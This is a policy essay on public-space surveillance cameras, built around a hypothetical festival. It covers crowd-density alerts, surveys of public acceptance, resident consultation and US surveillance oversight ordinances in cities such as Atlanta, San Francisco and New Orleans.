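The main failure on the night of the 2022 Halloween crush in Itaewon, a nightlife district in Seoul, was the response to warnings. The first caller told the emergency line at 6.34 p.m. that people might be crushed to death, almost four hours before the disaster. Police received 11 such calls and sent officers in response to four. Automatic alerts from Seoul's density cameras could help, because a density reading is harder to dismiss than one frightened caller and the log shows who received it.

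It is much less certain whether the cameras have prevented a crush. Seoul had no comparable disaster at Halloween in 2023 or 2024, but most years before 2022 were also free of crushes, and the city had also added barriers, one-way walking routes and many more police. A useful evaluation would record whether staff acted on each red alert and how quickly the crowd density fell. It would also count the dangerous crowds that staff noticed before the software did.

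Crowd-monitoring software did not prevent a deadly crush at the 2025 Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival in Prayagraj, northern India. The authorities had installed about 2,700 cameras, about 300 of them with AI, to warn of dangerous crowding. Before dawn on 29 January, one of the holiest bathing days, people broke through barriers near where the rivers meet and trampled pilgrims who were lying on the ground. The state government first reported 30 deaths and later raised the figure to 37, while the BBC counted at least 82.

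Officials on the spot had recognised the danger. A video shot before the crush shows the region's senior administrator telling pilgrims by loudspeaker that a stampede was likely and that they should get up and leave. Another alert would have added little. He needed clear ground, open exits and a way to hold back people still arriving, all of which have to be in place hours earlier. The software may have prevented crowding on other days, so the disaster does not prove it was useless. But a city cannot count a camera network as crowd protection unless someone can act on its warnings.

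The supervisor at the invented festival therefore needs the authority to close the street without phoning anyone first. She also needs enough stewards at each entrance to close it, and a safe place for them to send the people they turn away. If closing the side roads takes ten minutes, a warning one minute before a zone becomes dangerous is too late, so she should set the alarm to go off at a lower threshold or post stewards at those roads from the start.

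### Rules for events

A city can apply five rules to any gathering.

1. Keep density warnings separate from identification. Use different equipment under different managers, so that nobody can turn a crowd counter into a face scanner on the day.
2. Keep no record of who attended. This covers face templates, routes, lists of number plates parked nearby and any video that police could search later. If there is an accident or a violent offence, investigators can keep the minutes that show it.
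3. Treat protests more strictly than fairs. Where attendance would reveal a belief, a sexuality or an ethnic background, apply the stricter terms to the festival or procession too. Officials should imagine the record in the hands of a government hostile to the people in it.
4. Consult the organisers before choosing equipment. They know where queues form and which visitors are afraid of the police. They cannot consent for everyone who comes, but they can say whether a plan would keep people away.
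5. Switch on a warning system only when a named person has the power, staff and space to act on it.

The third rule will annoy police who expect trouble at a march. They can still send officers, film an assault as it happens and investigate afterwards. The rule stops them from recording thousands of peaceful people in case one of them misbehaves. It must also apply whatever the march is about, because a city that relaxes it for groups it dislikes is punishing people for their opinions.

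| Version of the invented festival | At a street fair | At a protest march |
|---|---|---|
| Density colours only | Acceptable if the supervisor can close the entrances | Acceptable at narrow points, after talks with the organisers |
| Stored video | Fails the second rule unless the city limits it to accidents and offences | No routine recording |
| Live face matching | Fails as a routine measure; at most a lawful emergency search, such as for an abducted child | No, except for an imminent threat to life that the law covers |

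At the fair, a staffed meeting point and wristbands with a parent's phone number would reunite most lost children with their families sooner than face matching, and would not require scanning 50,000 faces. Police may still argue for face matching as a way to find lost children.

An event can fall into more than one category. For example, a campaign group might get permission to march down a street where a festival is being held. The density devices can stay on, because marchers can also be crushed. If the city has installed cameras to record accidents, it should cover the lenses before the march arrives. The marchers could then see that these cameras are not filming them, without having to trust a setting in the control room.

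## Finding out whether residents accept the programme

Visitors to the hypothetical festival have to trust the city to delete a crowd counter's images because they cannot check this for themselves, as marchers can check that a lens is covered. People's trust in an agency is different from its trustworthiness, which depends on what the equipment can store, who can search the data and what happens to officials who break the rules. In 2023, for example, residents of Trento who trusted the city to anonymise its street recordings would have been mistaken.

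Surveys can measure whether residents trust a camera programme, but not whether it deserves their trust. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), which examines online age checks, warns that surveys do not separate appropriate trust from inappropriate trust, and may not predict what people will do. The same limits apply to surveys about public cameras. A city with good publicity and careless data handling could score better than a careful city that has told residents nothing.

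People may also put up with cameras because they see no way to stop them, and a survey usually records this as acceptance. Todt, Kablo and colleagues, in *The city isn’t uploading me to TikTok*, asked 172 people in Germany about six kinds of sensor before and after they walked through a mock station turnstile. At the start, 21 per cent had no privacy concerns about video cameras. About half of this group mentioned safety, and about half said being filmed was normal and they were used to it. Being used to cameras is weak evidence of wanting them, so a survey could ask people whether they would keep the cameras if they could vote to remove them. Resigned people and supporters should answer that question differently.

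Some of the participants' lack of concern came from a misunderstanding. Most of those who were unconcerned about radar, lidar or depth cameras thought that these sensors collect little personal data and cannot identify anyone, although researchers have used all three to identify people by their gait. Half of the participants also saw live displays of what the sensors recorded, which made them more aware of the risks, but they still underestimated what the sensors can reveal. The participants were 23 years old on average and most had an IT background, so the wider public may well know less.

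### Cameras in cities and cameras on one's own street

*Balancing privacy and trust* (Guazzo, Rosati and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dublin City University and its partners, surveyed a stratified sample of 1,920 US residents online about traffic cameras whose images are analysed by software. Participants reported how much they trusted technology in general, whether they thought government surveillance was necessary, what motives they thought the government had, and how intrusive the cameras felt. The researchers then examined how these views related to trust in the government's use of the cameras, privacy concerns, and acceptance of the cameras in cities generally and in the participant's own area.

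People who trusted the government's use of the cameras were more willing to accept them in cities generally, but no more willing to accept them nearby. Privacy concerns reduced acceptance in both cases, but much more strongly nearby. TrustLAB's *Balancing Privacy and Trust*, a summary on the university's website, says that the effect of trust "reversed" in people's own neighbourhoods, which would mean that trusting people were less willing than others to have a camera nearby. The paper's abstract is the safer guide, and it reports that trust had no effect on local acceptance.

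TrustLAB suggests two reasons for the gap. Residents may never notice the benefits of an unobtrusive camera, and cities often install cameras without consulting nearby residents. Another possible reason is that a resident passes the camera on her own street several times a day, so it records far more about her than cameras elsewhere do. The survey measured opinions at one moment and cannot show which explanation is right, or whether a city that won more trust would meet less resistance. It does show why a citywide poll is a poor guide to opinion on one street. In a citywide poll about the invented festival, most respondents would live nowhere near the cameras.

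Trust depended most on what people thought the cameras were for and whether they considered surveillance necessary. TrustLAB therefore advises councils to explain what a camera captures, how long the data is kept and who can see it, since vague talk of "innovation" is less effective.

### How support changes with the use

*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, selected at random from a large panel. Of these, 64 per cent supported police use of facial recognition and 11 per cent opposed it. Support for live use depended heavily on where police used it.

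| Place | Share who found live facial recognition acceptable there |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Train and bus stations | 70% |
| Protests and demonstrations | 64% |
| Shopping centres and high streets | 61% |
| Festivals and carnivals | 55% |
| Public parks | 45% |
| Around places of worship | 38% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

The invented festival takes place on a residential street, so the police could quote the 55 per cent figure and the street's residents could quote the 37 per cent figure.

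In the United States, the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports a 2026 survey of 1,435 adults. It found that 88.3 per cent accepted plate readers for finding missing or abducted children, but only 17.7 per cent accepted them for monitoring protests. The British figure for protests was 64 per cent. The two results come from different countries, technologies and samples, and from different questions. The British question was about police looking for wanted people at protests, while the American one was about monitoring the protests themselves.

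Support also depends on who operates the system. *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026) reports a vendor's poll of 2,000 British adults, in which 81 per cent backed facial recognition for border control and 73 per cent backed its use by the police and security forces. Support was weaker for its use in shops and schools.

The public seems to care less than lawyers do about whether the software identifies people. In the survey about France's Olympic experiment, cameras that can recognise a particular person were almost as popular as cameras that cannot. People may care more about what happens after someone is identified. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) asked 720 people in China, Europe and the United States about conventional traffic cameras, AI-enhanced cameras, and AI-enhanced cameras combined with public shaming of offenders. Respondents in all three regions liked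 the conventional cameras best and the shaming least, though Chinese respondents were more accepting of both AI versions than European and American respondents were.

### How surveys mislead

The American plate-reader survey can be cited for or against the readers. In it, 54.4 per cent opposed police use of the readers in their community. But when asked what police should do with existing programmes, 44.8 per cent wanted to keep them with new restrictions and 15.6 per cent wanted to keep them unchanged, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*. People who would not have chosen to buy the readers may still see some use in them once they are installed, so a city has reason to ask residents before it buys them.

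The result of a poll also depends on how its sponsor adds up the answers. 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry?* presents a poll by Hanwha Vision, a camera maker, that gets a "clear majority" for plate readers by counting the 34.8 per cent who said yes only with strict rules. The Home Office says 88 per cent found live facial recognition acceptable for locating suspects, but that includes 29 points from people who said "sometimes". Liberty, a British civil liberties group, stresses that more than four in ten people want laws in place before police use the technology. All these figures can be accurate, so a council should read the questions and answer options before it quotes a result.

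Surveys rarely mention cost. Verasight's *Most Americans don't know what their state spends on facial recognition* (2025) found that 52 per cent of 1,000 adults were unfamiliar with their state's spending on the technology. People who like the idea of cameras may prefer to spend the money on something else, such as more police on the streets, which was more popular in the French survey. Supporters may also assume that protections exist when they do not. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a survey of more than 2,000 adults, found significant gaps in people's awareness of how little regulation there is.

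The San Diego Police Department's *Crime & Tech* (2023) illustrates several of these problems. The department's contractor asked 914 residents how comfortable they would be with plate readers and public cameras for five purposes, from finding missing children to enforcing parking rules. The survey did not ask about cost, storage periods, protests or sharing with other agencies. YouGov (2025), by contrast, asked 8,832 American adults whether local governments should share plate data with federal agencies for immigration enforcement.

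San Diego recruited people through online advertisements and survey panels, and offered the questions only in English and Spanish. About 73 respondents were Asian, making up 8 per cent of the people who answered but 19 per cent of the weighted sample. Even in a perfectly random sample, a percentage based on 73 people could be off by 11 points. The department's report nevertheless suggested that Asian residents were among the most comfortable with the technology. Giving those 73 answers more weight cannot make up for the missing views of residents who speak only Vietnamese.

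The Home Office recruited extra people from ethnic minorities to reduce this problem. Two-thirds of all respondents said live facial recognition would not affect whether they entered an area. Another 17 per cent would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, and 4 per cent would avoid it completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away, which a city would miss if it reported only the majority's answer.

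### Amsterdam's scan bike

Residents can help to change a plan as well as give their opinion of it in surveys. The City of Amsterdam's Computer Vision Team has a bicycle whose cameras and software find building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets in the street. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Object Recognition Public Space*, the aim is to keep heavy objects off bridges and quay walls that might collapse under them.

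City of Amsterdam (2024) reports that 862 members of the city's research panel answered the team's survey about camera images in August 2023. About 66 per cent were positive about the cars that already scan for parking violations, and a majority thought it important to make people and number plates unrecognisable. The team used the survey to recruit a smaller panel, and in February 2024 ten residents met representatives of five research and education institutions. They discussed privacy, the city's duty to protect people's rights, and whether other agencies might misuse the technology.

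From April to June, residents worked with designers on the bike. They considered four options for its data, ranging from storing many images to keeping only the location of each object. They asked for lights and recognisable stickers on the bike, and for clarity about how much influence they had. Some found the team's communication channels awkward and preferred WhatsApp and email. In a street experiment that July, many passers-by did not fully understand what the bike was for, which supported the residents' request for better markings.

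The clearest change was that the team added a document to the city's decision-making process describing residents' hopes and worries and what the team is doing in response. The city also says that the sessions strengthened confidence in the project, but its English summary gives no before-and-after measurements. The ten participants volunteered after a survey and do not represent Amsterdam's residents as a whole, and the data options did not include not using the bike at all. The register lists the software as in use, and in June 2025 the field for its impact assessment was still empty. An assessment may exist, but residents could not find it there to check whether the project deserved their trust.

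openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes a panel with more at stake. Welfare recipients and their representatives advised on software for deciding which benefit applications needed further investigation, and the city eventually abandoned it. The account does not say that the panel's advice was the reason. Still, these members knew the system from the receiving end, as residents of a camera-covered housing block would.

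### Local rules and the proposed right to AI

If a city has no policy for its data, residents have little to comment on. *Behind the Lens* (Wolman, 2024) describes a University of Texas project on public cameras, led by Sharon Strover. Its focus groups showed a large gap between how much surveillance people believed there was and how much there is. Strover says that few government units have explicit rules for handling or sharing the data. Her colleague Atlas Wang has developed a model that gives users different levels of access, for instance by blurring faces for some of them. Wang calls the decision about who gets which level a question of governance.

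*Uneven Eyes* (2024), another paper from the Texas project, examined American surveillance ordinances, which are local laws that require agencies to disclose surveillance technology and get elected officials' approval for it. Many cities did not publish the reports that their ordinances required. The paper suggests that this could undermine public trust. It also makes trust harder to justify, because residents cannot check unpublished reports.

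The Texas researchers also describe older people as warier of surveillance than younger ones, but the large surveys found the opposite. In the American plate-reader survey, 67.6 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 were opposed, against 40.6 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In the Home Office survey, people under 35 were also more likely to object. The focus groups may have been thinking of phones and apps as well as police cameras. A city should not assume that young festival visitors do not mind being monitored.

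Two works by Mushkani (2026) propose giving residents some decision-making power. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* sets out a municipal "Right to AI" for software that scores or depicts public space. Residents would have authority at fixed points in a project, and a standing panel could recommend pausing, revising or recommissioning a system. The city would keep a public record of which values residents agree on and which they dispute. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, adds rights to notice, to documentation and to challenge a system, along with contract terms requiring vendors to cooperate.

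These are proposals, and the evidence for them comes from people in Montréal judging images of streets. In one study, 12 participants assessed 20 streets. They agreed more about visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive, and discussion narrowed some of their differences but did not remove them. These results support publishing the disagreements as well as an average. They do not show that a mayor who wanted a camera programme would listen to a residents' panel, or that the panel would stop the programme.

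### How consultation fails

Mushkani cites research showing that participation in public-sector AI often begins after officials have set the goals and chosen what to buy. Wilson and Dathan, in *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras*, report that the English councils of North Tyneside and Preston had enabled facial recognition on 193 and 130 cameras without consulting the public at all. North Tyneside runs police watchlists on all of its cameras, while Preston says it uses a watchlist on only one, inside a council building. Harlow announced a similar network in June 2026 and hoped to have it running for its town show that August, which left little time for anybody to object.

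National governments do this too. Policing Insight reports that the British government pledged £26 million for a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million for live facial recognition before its 12-week consultation had ended. The new legal rules were still undecided, but the pledges made it hard to believe that the consultation could still lead the government to reject the technology.

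A consultation can also start on time and still give residents no way to refuse the programme. If they may choose only between blurred and unblurred video, every answer counts as support for cameras. The city should list the best plan without cameras alongside these options, with its cost.

Open consultations can reveal objections that officials had missed, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people share them, because people with strong views are more likely to respond. The Scottish Police Authority's *Live Facial Recognition Report* (2025) covers 2,694 responses to a survey that was open for less than four weeks. Respondents split almost evenly, with 49 per cent comfortable with police use of live facial recognition and 48 per cent uncomfortable. The Home Office's random sample was far more favourable. Scots may think differently, but the gap may also reflect who chose to respond.

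Finally, officials can collect residents' answers and carry on as before. France's data protection authority, by contrast, changed its position on passenger counts after RATP objected. A city can make the results harder to ignore by publishing, before it consults residents, which answers would change its decision.

### A consultation for the festival

The events department in the invented example should consult residents on whether to add density counters to the stewards' plan. It should do this about eight months before the festival, before it invites bids.

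1. Publish two plans, stewards alone and stewards with counters, with the cost of each, what the counters record and who receives the readings.
2. Visit every home on the festival street, in the evening as well as the day, and ask each adult which plan they prefer. Report these answers separately from everyone else's.
3. Survey 800 randomly chosen adults in the city and nearby towns. Half read about a festival with counters and half about one without, and all say whether they would come.
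4. Hold paid meetings with people whom the survey is likely to miss, such as migrants, teenagers and people sleeping outdoors nearby. Community groups should choose the places and provide interpreters.
5. Publish the results within a month, including the objections, with a reply to each and a list of what has changed.

The leaflet should begin with the programme's purpose. *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context* (Waclawek, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024) tested two explanations of a crowd-counting project in Bamberg, Germany, on 197 people, most of them students. Those who read about the project's purpose scored 7.7 out of 10 on a comprehension test, and those who read how its sensors worked scored 7.0. The explanation made no clear difference to whether people accepted the project. A good leaflet may therefore help residents understand the plan without making them more likely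 to accept it.

The department should announce its stopping rules along with the plans. It will drop the counters if most of the street's residents who answer prefer stewards alone, or if the share of people who would come is at least ten percentage points lower with counters than without. A difference of up to seven points could be chance in a survey of this size. It will also drop them if one of the meetings shows that many in a group would stay away and that no change to the plan would reassure them. If fewer than half of the street's adults answer, the department should ask again rather than treat silence as approval.

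These rules let a few hundred people block a safety measure meant for 50,000. That would be hard to defend if the counters were the only protection against a crush, but the stewards' plan has to work without them. Approval has less force than refusal, because a majority in favour would not be individual consent and could not justify a system that is unlawful or fails to detect dangerous crowds.

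## Approval by elected officials and outside review

Even if residents prefer density counters to stewards alone, an elected body with the power to reject the purchase should take responsibility for it. A growing number of American cities have surveillance ordinances that give elected officials this decision. A council without such an ordinance can follow the same procedure by attaching conditions to the budget or the contract.

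### Eight steps and how they fail

*Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, describes what these laws have in common. An agency submits a plan for each surveillance technology, elected officials approve or reject the plan, and the agency reports regularly on how it uses the technology. A full procedure has eight steps.

| Step | Resulting document | Who can refuse | How the step fails in practice |
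|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Public list of every tool, its owner and its cost | The council, by withholding money until the list is complete | A narrow definition keeps tools off the list |
| Impact assessment | Analysis of risks and alternatives | The official who must sign it | Staff write it after choosing the vendor |
| Draft use policy | Rules on purposes, access and storage | The city's lawyers | "Any lawful purpose" permits almost everything |
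| Privacy board review | Public recommendation | Usually nobody, since the board only advises | The council ignores the advice or leaves seats empty |
| Public hearing | Record of comments and replies | Nobody | The city holds it on the night of the vote |
| Council vote | Resolution with conditions | The council | Members pass it in a batch of routine items |
| Annual report | Figures on use, results, complaints and cost | The council, by ending the approval | It arrives late or omits results |
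| Expiry date | End date in the resolution | The council, by doing nothing | The approval renews automatically |

The later steps depend on the inventory, because nobody reviews a tool missing from it. The civil liberties site Privacy SOS found that a draft ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, exempted "cameras installed in or on a police vehicle", which could also have exempted plate readers. A definition can also be too broad. San Francisco had to amend its ban on facial recognition because it covered city-owned phones that unlock by recognising the user's face. In Seattle, the chief technology officer decides which purchases count as surveillance technology, and the city publishes the decisions in its *CTO Quarterly Determination Reports*, so residents can dispute them.

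An impact assessment is useful only if councillors can check what it claims. For the invented festival, the entries could look like this.

| Subject | Vague entry | Entry that councillors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Improve public safety" | Warn the crowd supervisor within a minute when a zone reaches four people per square metre |
| Alternatives | "None identified" | Stewards alone, with their cost and their results at a smaller event |
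| Capability | "Face matching will be off" | The device has no image storage, and its radio link is too slow for video |
| Errors | "98% accurate" | Missed crowds and false alerts in staged tests, with the settings used |
| People affected | "All visitors" | Residents who cannot avoid the street, and groups whose members said they would stay away |
| Recipients | "Authorised partners" | The crowd supervisor, who may pass a warning to the emergency services |
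| Cost | The purchase price | The price plus staff hours, tests, signs and removal |

The assessment should cover everything the equipment can do, including functions the city does not plan to use. It should also name the official who accepts the remaining risks.

The ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) requires council approval before an agency asks companies for proposals, because staff who have spent months negotiating with a vendor have little reason to conclude that the city needs no cameras. An agency would also need approval to use existing equipment for a new purpose or to agree to share its data.

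Privacy boards are usually advisory. In 2023, San Diego's board recommended against a police plan for cameras and plate readers on streetlights, but the council approved it. Councillors at least had to overrule the board's written objection in public. Some cities give outsiders more power. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers in the US, the ordinance in Davis, California, lets people sue over violations, so residents can go to court even if the council doesn't act.

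### Where the ordinances came from

Oakland's procedure began with a dispute over a centre that the city and its port were building in 2013 to combine feeds from cameras, plate readers and other sensors across Oakland. After protests, the council restricted the centre to the port in 2014. In 2016 it created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission of residents to review surveillance proposals in public. That year the ACLU and its partners launched a model law called Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS.

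San Francisco went further in May 2019, when it became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. The same ordinance required the city's elected board to approve other surveillance technology. By February 2020, 15 jurisdictions had CCOPS ordinances, according to *New CCOPS on the Beat*, a report by the New York campaign group S.T.O.P. and a law firm. There are now 26, covering nearly 18 million people, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* (2026).

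Some cities have since loosened their rules. KCBS Radio's *Privacy advocates slam SF mayor's biz-backed security camera proposal* describes a plan by London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, to let police watch private cameras live during investigations and some public events. The city's Board of Supervisors approved a temporary version in 2022. Two years later, voters passed a measure that lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. Councils find it much harder to reject a tool once officers have used it for a year.

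In February 2026, Austin's council passed the *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (City of Austin, 2026), a resolution telling staff to draft an ordinance by late March. The council adopted the ordinance by ten votes to none on 23 April, according to *Item 29* (Y'ALL, City Hall, 2026), an unofficial record of council business. The ordinance applies to every city department, so it also covers traffic and park cameras. An Anchorage Assembly ordinance text (2026) cites the Supreme Court's geofence decision in its preamble, which suggests that councils are starting to respond to the courts' concern about location records.

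### Atlanta's three levels

In *Atlanta City Council members still wary of Atlanta's surveillance tech*, Abusaid (2026) reports that Atlanta police own nearly 2,600 cameras and can use 730 plate readers, which about 2,000 people can search. Police can also access more than 28,000 private cameras connected to their network and request footage from another 17,500 belonging to businesses and homeowners. At a council session in November 2026, city staff could not provide a detailed list of the police department's surveillance technology or say exactly what it cost.

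The council debated a three-level system at that session. The ACLU of Georgia described the draft as it stood on 3 December.

| Level | Examples | Requirements in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| I: routine | Cameras in city buildings, police dashboard cameras | No impact report, use policy or council approval under the ordinance |
| II: material surveillance | Plate readers, new public-safety camera networks, some drone programmes | Impact report and use policy |
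| III: high impact | Facial recognition, persistent tracking of individuals, AI that profiles or ranks people, major links between databases | Impact report, use policy, public hearing and council approval |

With levels, staff don't have to write a long report about every dashboard camera. But classification becomes the most important decision, because the council votes only on level III. Plate readers are in level II, even though a large plate-reader network that keeps its data for months can track individuals persistently, which belongs in level III. If the invented festival were in Atlanta, its density counters would probably count as a new public-safety camera network, and the council would not have to vote on them.

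The council approved the rules by 14 votes to none on 7 December, according to DiRienzo (2026) in *Atlanta approves three-tier review for police facial recognition*. Toone (2026), in *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance*, identifies the measure as Ordinance 26-O-1401. The adopted version requires a public inventory, impact reports, use policies, regular audits and annual reports, according to the local news site Focal News (2026) in *Atlanta City Council Unanimously Approves Sweeping Surveillance Oversight Ordinance*. The ordinance also creates an oversight panel and limits surveillance technology to approved public safety purposes.

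The ordinance bans discriminatory and viewpoint-based use, so police may not film a march because they dislike its message. They could still film every march, since that would treat all opinions alike. Enforcing the ban also requires proof of motive, which will be hard to find unless officers record a specific reason for each use and someone outside the department reads those reasons.

An earlier Focal News report, *Atlanta City Council Weighs Surveillance Oversight Ordinance with ACLU-Backed Review Panel* (2026), described a draft ordinance with a review panel of council members, community representatives and a technical expert chosen by the ACLU of Georgia. The draft also barred vendors from selling personal data and required monthly police audits, with violations reported to the council. In an ACLU of Georgia article, *Atlantans Are Organizing Against Mass Surveillance. City Leaders Need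 to Listen*, Shedlock (2026) complained that the audits seemed optional and that the draft no longer had remedies for improperly collected data. The group also objected that people would need to file public records requests to see reports and audit findings.

The accounts of the vote do not settle these disputes. Focal News describes the audits as mandatory, but it does not give the panel's final membership or say what happens to data that police collect in violation of the rules. A city that wants to copy Atlanta should work from the signed ordinance, because these details determine whether anyone can enforce it.

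Some critics thought the approach was too weak. On the day of the vote, Devin Franklin of the Southern Center for Human Rights said that procedures to regulate surveillance were "not the same as protecting people from surveillance abuse", according to 95.5 WSB's *ACLU of Georgia calls for stronger privacy protections against surveillance technology* (2026). A procedure can even help a bad programme, since officials can point to the vote when people complain. This is a better reason to combine approval rules with outright bans, as San Francisco did, than to have no approval rules, because without them police could buy the same equipment and tell nobody.

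### Fort Collins and Los Angeles

Fort Collins, Colorado, has been drafting a citywide policy. Its *Balancing Privacy and Public Benefit* lists safer buses and trails, traffic safety and the detection of utility leaks among the technology's benefits, and tracking, vendor misuse and "mission and scope creep" (function creep) among the concerns. Both lists are sensible, and the policy's reach beyond policing is a strength. But the stated aim of balancing privacy and public benefit leaves open who may refuse a camera when the two conflict. If the decision belongs to the head of the department that wants the camera, the city will usually buy it.

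*Protecting Privacy Makes a Smarter L.A* (2021), a report by the Los Angeles Controller, the city's elected financial watchdog, found that the city had no definition of surveillance technology, no inventory of it and no formal impact assessment. Each department made its own arrangements. A state audit in 2020 had found that every computer assigned to Los Angeles police staff included license plate reader software, whatever the person's job, so about 13,000 employees had access. The police had no privacy policy for plate readers, although state law required one. They later said they had fixed these problems.

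The Controller recommended a definition and inventory, a standard assessment published on a single web page, a privacy board that meets in public, and a new assessment whenever a department substantially changes a system or its use of the data. These measures would make surveillance much easier to see, and the last one covers software updates that allow a system built to count people to track them. None of them requires a council vote on each technology, as Seattle and Oakland do. A Los Angeles department could therefore publish an assessment that shows alarming risks and still use the technology.

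### Whether the ordinances work

Early reviews were hopeful. S.T.O.P. found that compliance seemed to be giving the public more insight into tools many residents had not known about. A review of local laws published in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, also called the procedures promising, but warned that vendors could use nondisclosure agreements to shield their products from scrutiny. If an agency has agreed to keep a system's accuracy secret, the council can't assess that system.

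According to the City of San Francisco's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025), the city had 53 use policies by August 2024, but 31 technologies that predated the ordinance still had none. No office was responsible for monitoring compliance. Reports were late, and so were disclosures about the privacy risks of tools agencies had used in emergencies. The report also found conflicts of interest in the handling of complaints. Smaller cities should expect these problems too, since San Francisco has them despite having one of the best-known ordinances. The Texas researchers' finding about unpublished reports also suggests this.

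Seattle has more outside checks. The city publishes annual reports on how surveillance technology affects different communities, as well as separate reviews by its auditor and its inspector general. These reviewers can find things that the police would leave out of their own reports.

Nobody seems to keep a national count of how often councils refuse a technology. Refusals appear to be rare, which could mean that councils approve whatever police want. It could also mean that agencies drop their worst ideas before the vote, or that boards negotiate shorter storage periods and narrower purposes. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing the first draft of each use policy with the version that passed, and by looking for proposals that agencies withdrew. The existing evidence mostly shows whether cities produced the required documents, so it cannot show whether residents of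 cities with ordinances are watched less.

Getting approval takes considerable work. According to a report by the City of San Diego, staff originally had a year to get the city's existing technologies approved. They had to list all the technologies, write a use policy and an impact report for each, and hold a community meeting in every council district where a technology would be located. San Diego has nine districts, so a citywide system would need nine meetings. Staff also had to send the privacy board at least one technology a month. At that minimum pace, the board would have received only twelve in the year. The council later extended the deadline.

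Austin's agenda listed its ordinance as having no fiscal impact. That is hard to reconcile with San Diego's experience, unless the departments already have staff with time for the reviews. Reviews are likely to be late if the council doesn't fund them.

### New Orleans and the private camera network

Juhasz (2020) reports in *City Council Bans Police From Using Facial Recognition Technology* that the New Orleans council voted 6 to 1 in December 2020 to ban police use of facial recognition, phone-tracking devices called StingRays, predictive policing software and systems that track people by their characteristics. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that police were using facial recognition, which they had denied for years. The original bill would also have created approval, oversight and reporting rules, but the council weakened it drastically before the vote, according to The Lens'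 *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

The ban lasted about a year and a half. In July 2022, the council allowed police to use facial recognition to identify suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state centre, and the department had to report its searches to the council. The rules did not allow police to use the technology for general surveillance of public places.

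In May 2025, The Washington Post reported that police had been receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras in the city. The cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and an app sent officers the name and location of anyone who seemed to match. Since early 2023, the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, including some for non-violent offences. The police left these cases out of their required reports to the council. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, had suspended the automatic alerts that April while she checked whether they were legal.

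Soon afterwards, ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA's cameras helped state police find one of them. Many residents would see that as a good reason to keep the network. In the summer of 2025, the council considered an ordinance to allow live facial recognition. New Orleans's value as a precedent depends partly on what became of that proposal, since the suspension was only a decision by the police superintendent and a successor could reverse it.

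The reporting rule failed because the council relied on the police to disclose their own breaches. A second weakness was ownership, since a law that covers only what a city buys would not apply to an officer who installs a free app. An ordinance should also cover information that officials receive from cameras the city does not own. San Francisco had a similar gap. The Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies at least five times to run face searches that they could not legally run themselves.

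Gifts raise the same problem. Abusaid reports that a private charity, the Atlanta Police Foundation, funds many of the plate readers that the city's police use. Atlanta's draft covered donated technology as well as contracts, which is one of its better features. A former police chief interviewed in *Cities have power over surveillance technology* (Lawrence, 2026) advises cities to start by tracing the funding, although New Orleans would also have had to trace where the alerts went.

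### The case against these laws

Police and some officials argue that approval takes too long. A detective may need a new tool this week, but a council might not consider it until spring. San Diego's procedure shows that this complaint can be fair, especially when staff must write a full report on a minor tool. Most ordinances handle emergencies by letting police act first and explain later. The explanation needs a short deadline, given San Francisco's late disclosures. A festival is not an emergency of this kind, because the city knows its date months in advance.

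The cost of reviews is a stronger reason to vary how closely a city reviews each tool than to skip reviews altogether. A city can assess 50 identical cameras in one report and hold hearings only for systems that identify or follow people. It should also compare the cost of a review with the cost of a bad purchase. Boston might have avoided paying for its festival test if it had spent a few days on the purpose section of an impact assessment.

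The most serious objection to requiring approval is that cases will go unsolved. Atlanta's police chief, Darin Schierbaum, told councillors that cameras and plate readers had helped detectives solve more than 60 per cent of the city's homicides in 2026. The council president, Marci Collier Overstreet, said that residents of her former district had repeatedly asked for plate readers. These are strong reasons to consider the tools, although the chief's figure does not show how many homicides detectives would have solved without them. But an approval law does not ban the tools, and if plate readers help solve homicides, police should be able to persuade a council to approve them for that purpose.

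The ACLU of Georgia wants the city to delete data collected in breach of the ordinance and keep it out of court. This could let a guilty person go free, but without some penalty, officers would have little reason to obey the ordinance. Immediate deletion could also destroy proof of the misuse or footage that clears a defendant. A city could instead seal the data, let a court or an outside investigator examine it, and then delete it.

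### Approval conditions for the festival

If residents support the counters and the tests succeed, the council in the invented example could approve them on the following terms.

1. **Purpose.** The events department may use density counters for one day, to help the crowd supervisor prevent a crush. Any other use needs a new vote.
2. **Legal basis.** Before the department signs a contract, the city's lawyer publishes a statement of the law that permits the counters.
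3. **Equipment.** Each device sends one colour for its zone and has no means of storing images or sending video. An engineer chosen by the privacy board opens two devices at random on the day before the festival and publishes the findings.
4. **Identification.** Nobody may install software that matches faces, clothing, gait or number plates, or use alerts from anyone else's cameras that do so.
5. **Recipients.** Only the crowd supervisor's team receives the colours. The supervisor may pass warnings to the emergency services. The vendor receives no data from the festival.
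6. **Testing.** The department cancels the counters if they miss more than one of 60 staged dangerous crowds. It publishes the results and settings two weeks before the festival.
7. **Staffing.** The stewards' plan must work without the counters, and the supervisor has written authority to close the street.
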